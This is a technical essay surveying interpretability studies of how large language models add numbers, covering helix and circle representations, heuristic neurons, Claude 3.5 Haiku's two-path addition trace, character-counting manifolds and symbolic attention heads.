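Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%. The researchers modelled the vector for a number a as a weighted sum of nine basic patterns:

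a, together with cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

T is the period, the number of steps in one full turn. For the numbers 0 to 99, a period of 10 is a frequency of 10, and a period of 5 is a frequency of 20. A circle combined with a straight line makes a helix. With a period of 10, the numbers 6, 16 and 26 are directly above one another on the helix. The model's helix has four circles and one shared line.

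To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, they ran it on one sum and replaced the vector for the first number with a vector for a different number. They measured how much this raised the logit of the new right answer and took the largest increase over all layers.

| Replacement vector | Rise in the new answer's logit |
|---|---|
| The model's own vector | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| Circles without the line | 6.83 |
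| First nine principal components | 6.13 |
| Polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

The helix recovers 86% of the full effect. When the researchers shuffled the order of the numbers before fitting, the helix had no such effect, so it isn't flexible enough to fit anything. It did less well on some other tasks, such as multiplication by 1.5, where it recovered 5.16 out of 7.86 and nine principal components recovered 6.65. The models' number vectors must have structure that the helix leaves out.

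Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add with a version of Clock, the algorithm that adds angles. For 36 + 59, 36 is at 0.6 of a turn on the circle with period 10, and 59 is at 0.9. The sum is 1.5 turns, which is the same position as half a turn, where every number ending in 5 lies. On the circle with period 100, the sum is at 0.95 of a turn. All four periods divide 100, so 95 and 195 have the same position on every circle and differ only in their position on the straight line.

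In GPT-J, a small set of attention heads copies the helices for the two numbers to the last token. MLP layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers convert it into logits. When researchers kept about 1% of the neurons and replaced the others with their averages, GPT-J still answered 80% of the prompts. When they replaced the inputs of the kept neurons with fitted waves, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs.

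This evidence does not fully support the name Clock. The researchers could not isolate how the MLP layers turn two helices into one, the step that separates Clock from Pizza in toy networks. The helix for the sum also had a weaker effect in Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models, and the researchers suggest that Llama may use other methods as well.

The models could in principle add positions along a straight line, but the researchers suggest that they use circles because small errors matter less there. A line fitted to GPT-J's number vectors explained 99.7% of the variance. Yet adding along this line gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of sums below 100, while GPT-J itself got more than 80% right. On a line 100 steps long, a small error is enough to land on the neighbouring number, whereas neighbours on the circle with period 10 are 36 degrees apart. Using several frequencies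 gives toy networks similar protection against error.

### Calendar sums by ordinary addition

The calendar circles and the number helix both exist in Llama-3.1-8B, so the model could use either to find the month that comes six months after August. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that it uses the numbers. It adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 to February.

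The addition happens mainly in the MLP of layer 18. When the researchers copied the result of 6 + 8 from a plain sum into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied the result of "six months after August" into a plain sum, it answered 14. The model also distinguished sums of 9 and 21, although both lead to September. On some questions it got wrong, such as twenty months after October, it computed the right sum but failed to convert it to a month.

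The researchers used distributed alignment search to find the places to copy, but this method can mislead because it trains a map until the swaps work. To avoid this problem, they also trained probes only to read waves from ordinary sums, then used the probes' directions to change answers about months, weekdays and hours. The waves had periods such as 2, 5 and 10, not 12 or 7. They had to make the waves ten times their normal size, so other information in the model probably also affects the answer.

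After copying from a calendar question, the model sometimes answered 114 instead of 14, which fits this account well. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't represent the hundreds digit in calendar questions because the sums are always small. The numbers 14 and 114 also have the same positions on the helix's circles.

Llama does represent the months in a circle at the word "August", but a circle for the answer appears only in layers 22 to 25. The model has already done the addition by then, so the answer circle can't be what produces the sum. A toy transformer trained only on addition mod 12 would have to use waves that fit a cycle of 12, but Llama reuses a method it already has for adding numbers. Feucht and colleagues studied only Llama, so Mistral 7B may work differently.

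Toy networks can also hold information that they don't use in the expected way. *Represented Is Not Computed* (Darade and Thorat, 2026) trained small transformers to find one digit of a number N written in base B. For position D, the answer is N/Bᴰ rounded down, mod B. Linear probes at the token for D could read both Bᴰ and N/Bᴰ almost perfectly. The researchers then replaced what the output positions read from that token with information from another problem. If only N or B differed between the problems, the answer never changed, but if D differed, it changed to the other problem's answer 99.84% of the time. The output positions therefore read D from that token but did not use the Bᴰ and N/Bᴰ values stored there.

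### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) also studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with two Llama 3 models, but reached a conclusion that seems to contradict the helix account. They argue that these models do arithmetic by combining many neurons that each apply a heuristic (a partial rule that is useful on some inputs), rather than by running a general algorithm or memorising answers.

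One neuron in Llama3-8B is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as an even first number. For 226 − 68, each active neuron raises the logits of many wrong answers as well as the right one, but more of them raise the logit of 158 than of any other answer.

For each of the four basic operations, the researchers selected the 200 most important neurons in each of 16 layers. A program matched 91% of these neurons to at least one heuristic. It counted a match when more than 60% of a neuron's strongest responses fell where the heuristic predicted, so many of the matches may be rough.

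Ablations supported the idea that the neurons work together. Removing all neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the relevant prompts by an average of 29 percentage points, from a baseline of 95%, and had less effect on other prompts. Removing neurons from all the heuristics that apply to a given prompt lowered accuracy much more. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 neurons per layer was enough to bring it close to zero. The heuristics developed gradually during that model's training, with no sign that they replaced an earlier method. However, the analysis began at step 23,000, when the model was already good at arithmetic, so it could have missed one.

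The two accounts partly describe the same thing at different scales. The helix describes the vectors in the residual stream, and the heuristics describe neurons that read from those vectors and add to them. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 follows a heuristic, and its activity is also a wave with period 10. Feucht and colleagues found this connection directly in Llama-3.1-8B. In layer 18, they identified 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer, that help with both plain sums and calendar questions. These neurons fall into groups by period, and each group contributes to the circle with the same period.

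We can't use the ablations to distinguish between the accounts, because removing neurons that respond to sums ending in 5 should reduce accuracy on exactly those sums, whether we call the neurons heuristics or parts of a wave. Crude parts also don't rule out a general algorithm, since in modular addition a few crude waves together give an exact rule.

The main disagreement is over how systematic the collection is. A model that adds with a complete set of waves should treat all pairs of numbers in much the same way, whereas a bag of heuristics could have gaps almost anywhere. GPT-J's mistakes somewhat favour waves. Among its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high, so the last digit was usually right. When Llama3-8B got a prompt wrong, it did not lack relevant heuristic neurons, but those neurons raised the right answer's logit slightly less than they did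 on prompts it got right.

I find no strong reason to treat the helix and the heuristics as rival methods for adding small numbers. The heuristic account is broader, covering all four operations and numbers up to 1,000. About 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it, and the helix fit multiplication less well, so a single set of waves is unlikely to explain all four operations.

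### Two paths for 36 + 59

In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They trained a second network to imitate the model's MLP layers using features that are mostly inactive, then followed how the active features influenced one another.

The trace has two paths. One uses the numbers' approximate sizes to estimate that the sum is near 92. The other uses only their last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. The model combines the two results to get 95.

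This works because any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. If the estimate narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, for example, 95 is the only candidate. The estimate can therefore be several units off and the answer will still be exact. The last-digit path doesn't need to pass on the carried 1, because the estimate of the sum already includes it.

If the estimate is too far off, the answer should be wrong by 10, GPT-J's most common error. Kantamneni and Tegmark considered whether GPT-J was failing to carry, but answers that were 10 too low were no more likely when the last digits added up to more than 10. They attribute the errors to the final layers, which also raise the logits of numbers 10 above and 10 below the right answer.

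The two paths run in parallel on the same input, which is the first sense of coexistence. Each path supplies something the other lacks, so neither could take over, whereas a memorising circuit or a general rule can give a complete answer by itself. If the trace is right, ablating the last-digit path should leave answers of roughly the right size, and ablating the size path should leave the last digit intact.

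*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports similar parts in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, where individual neurons track the last digit of a sum, its tens digit, or whether it is even. This makes it unlikely that the features in Haiku are only a product of the imitation network, but it doesn't establish that Llama combines its parts in the same way. The philosophy paper *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) objects to the term "the addition circuit" because the phrase suggests one self-contained mechanism, whereas researchers have found several that interact.

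### Counting characters along a curve

Large language models also learn to count when a text requires it. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, Anthropic, October 2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. The model receives only tokens, which vary in length, so it has to add up the characters since the last line break and work out whether the next word fits.

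The study found that the vectors for different counts lie along a smooth curve that bends through a few dimensions. It also found features that are each active over a limited range of counts and together cover the whole curve. The researchers compare these features to place cells, which are brain cells that become active when an animal is in a particular location.

An invented example shows how both descriptions can be true. Suppose one feature is strongest at 30 characters and fades to zero at 20 and 40, while the next is strongest at 40 and fades to zero at 30 and 50. At 33 characters, the first has a strength of 0.7 and the second 0.3. Adding their directions in these proportions gives a point three tenths of the way from the vector for 30 to the vector for 40, and this point moves gradually toward the vector for 40 as the count rises. The features therefore trace a chain of short straight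 segments that closely follows the curve. This is the third sense of coexistence, because the features and the curve describe the same vectors.

A list of features leaves out the order and spacing of the counts, so it doesn't show that the feature for 30 is next to the one for 40. The number of features isn't a property of the model, because a larger dictionary could divide the same curve into more, shorter pieces.

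The model uses this geometry to calculate. Some attention heads twist the curve for the current count so that it lines up with the curve for the line width when the end of the line is near. The same transformation works for every count, which would be hard to see by examining the features one at a time.

Fitting a curve usually requires knowing which quantity to look for, whereas a dictionary can reveal features nobody expected. A fitted curve also includes points that the model may never use, as the weekday circle does. This is less of a concern for character counts, because ordinary text produces every whole number in the range. The researchers also changed the model's line breaks by intervening on the count, and found that certain sequences of characters could disrupt the count.

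### Heads that handle abstract symbols

Neither the helix nor the counting curve is symbolic in the sense used here, because each depends on which number is involved. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for rules that work with any item in Llama3-70B. In a prompt of this kind, the model might see

fig lamp fig, cup road cup, tree moon

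and have to continue with "tree". The words follow the pattern ABA. If the pattern were ABB, the answer would be "moon".

They found three kinds of attention head that work in sequence. Symbol abstraction heads in early layers replace the words with something like the symbols A and B, based on which words match. Symbolic induction heads in the middle layers then predict the next symbol, which here is A. Retrieval heads in later layers find the word that A stands for in the current example.

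*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reports the first of these steps in a model its researchers trained themselves. They copied the outputs of attention heads between prompts with different patterns, and found three heads in the first layer that behaved as if they represented the abstract symbol. Copying an output that represented the word "tree" should transfer that word to the new prompt, whereas copying one that represented A or B should change which position in the pattern the answer comes from. The heads' attention patterns and the similarities between their outputs also matched those in large models.

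Yang and colleagues argue that these results point towards a resolution of the old dispute between symbolic and neural accounts of reasoning. The heads provide something close to variables, and a code could store them with the words as fillers and A and B as roles. But implementationalism and limitivism disagree about whether the symbols are exact or only approximate, and finding the heads doesn't settle that. The prompts also define the pattern by exact repetition, which is rare in everyday reasoning.

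### Numbers written digit by digit

Nearly all the evidence on addition comes from numbers that fit into a single token. Llama3.1-8B has one token for each number from 0 to 999, while the tokenizers of GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-7B split most two- and three-digit numbers. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) restricts its arithmetic experiments to Llama for this reason. A model that writes one digit at a time has to work out carries in advance, as Quirke and Barez's addition network does.

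*Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) used distributed alignment search to find 22 directions in Gemma4-12B-it that control its answers to addition and subtraction problems. The 11 directions most closely aligned with waves recovered only 23% of the effect of all 22. In Llama3.1-8B, the equivalent figure was 84%.

Gemma appears to compute the whole answer before writing it. The researchers separated the 22 directions into nine that determine the next digit and 13 that have almost no effect on it. They then swapped only the 13 directions between pairs of answers with the same first digit, such as 52 and 57. The model still wrote the 5, but in 77.6% of cases its second digit came from the other answer. A second model, Ministral-3-14B, showed the same pattern.

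Gemma can also read a sum from an image. Directions learned from text worked only partly on images, and vice versa, with recovery averaging 53.2% for the same operation. A single rotation and rescaling raised recovery to 91.4% on sums that weren't used to fit the rotation. The model seems to arrange numbers the same way for text and images, but along different axes.

Other work on separate digits has found different geometries. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) describes how, when a language model adds several numbers, vectors cluster around the ten digits and each cluster divides into strands according to the incoming carry. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports that a small transformer trained on multiplication stores the carry as an angle on a ring. This network got 89% of problems completely right with spaces between the digits, but 1% without them.

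Changing the format can therefore determine whether a network learns to carry at all. So one cannot infer directly from the helix in single-token models how a model with digit tokens adds, or from sums below 200 how a model adds long numbers. Nikankin and colleagues also warn that their analysis might turn out differently for models that split numbers into digits.

### Other differences from toy training

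Training can fit all of a toy transformer's weights to its one task. A large model learns many tasks at once and can reuse what it learned for one in another. It may therefore not use the circuit that a small network learns for the same task, even if both contain the same shapes. Llama's calendar sums are the clearest example.

Researchers rarely know which sums a language model has seen in training, or how often, so a correct answer to 36 + 59 could come from calculation, memory or both. Accuracy alone can't show which. In modular addition, researchers know exactly which pairs they left out of training, so a correct answer to one of those pairs is evidence of a general rule. Natural text also has patterns of its own that can produce a circle, as the month circle in raw word counts showed.

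The tools cover much less of a large model than of a toy one. For modular addition, Nanda and colleagues could check their formula on every possible input. In language models, researchers usually select the most important neurons and test them on prompts that the model already answers correctly. Nikankin and colleagues' circuit accounted for 96% of the model's performance by their measure, but only on such prompts. Dictionaries of features add uncertainty because their known failures, according to Barez and colleagues, include duplicate features and features that change with the random initialization. Finding one method in a large model is therefore weak evidence that it has no others, and the number of features is a poor guide to the number of mechanisms.

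Most of the experiments also require an immediate answer. Juan and colleagues switched off Gemma's thinking mode, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Models that write out steps can carry digits in the text, where the procedure may look like the one taught in school, whatever happens inside each step. The contrast between Llama and Gemma is another reason not to assume that current frontier models use the helix or any other single mechanism.
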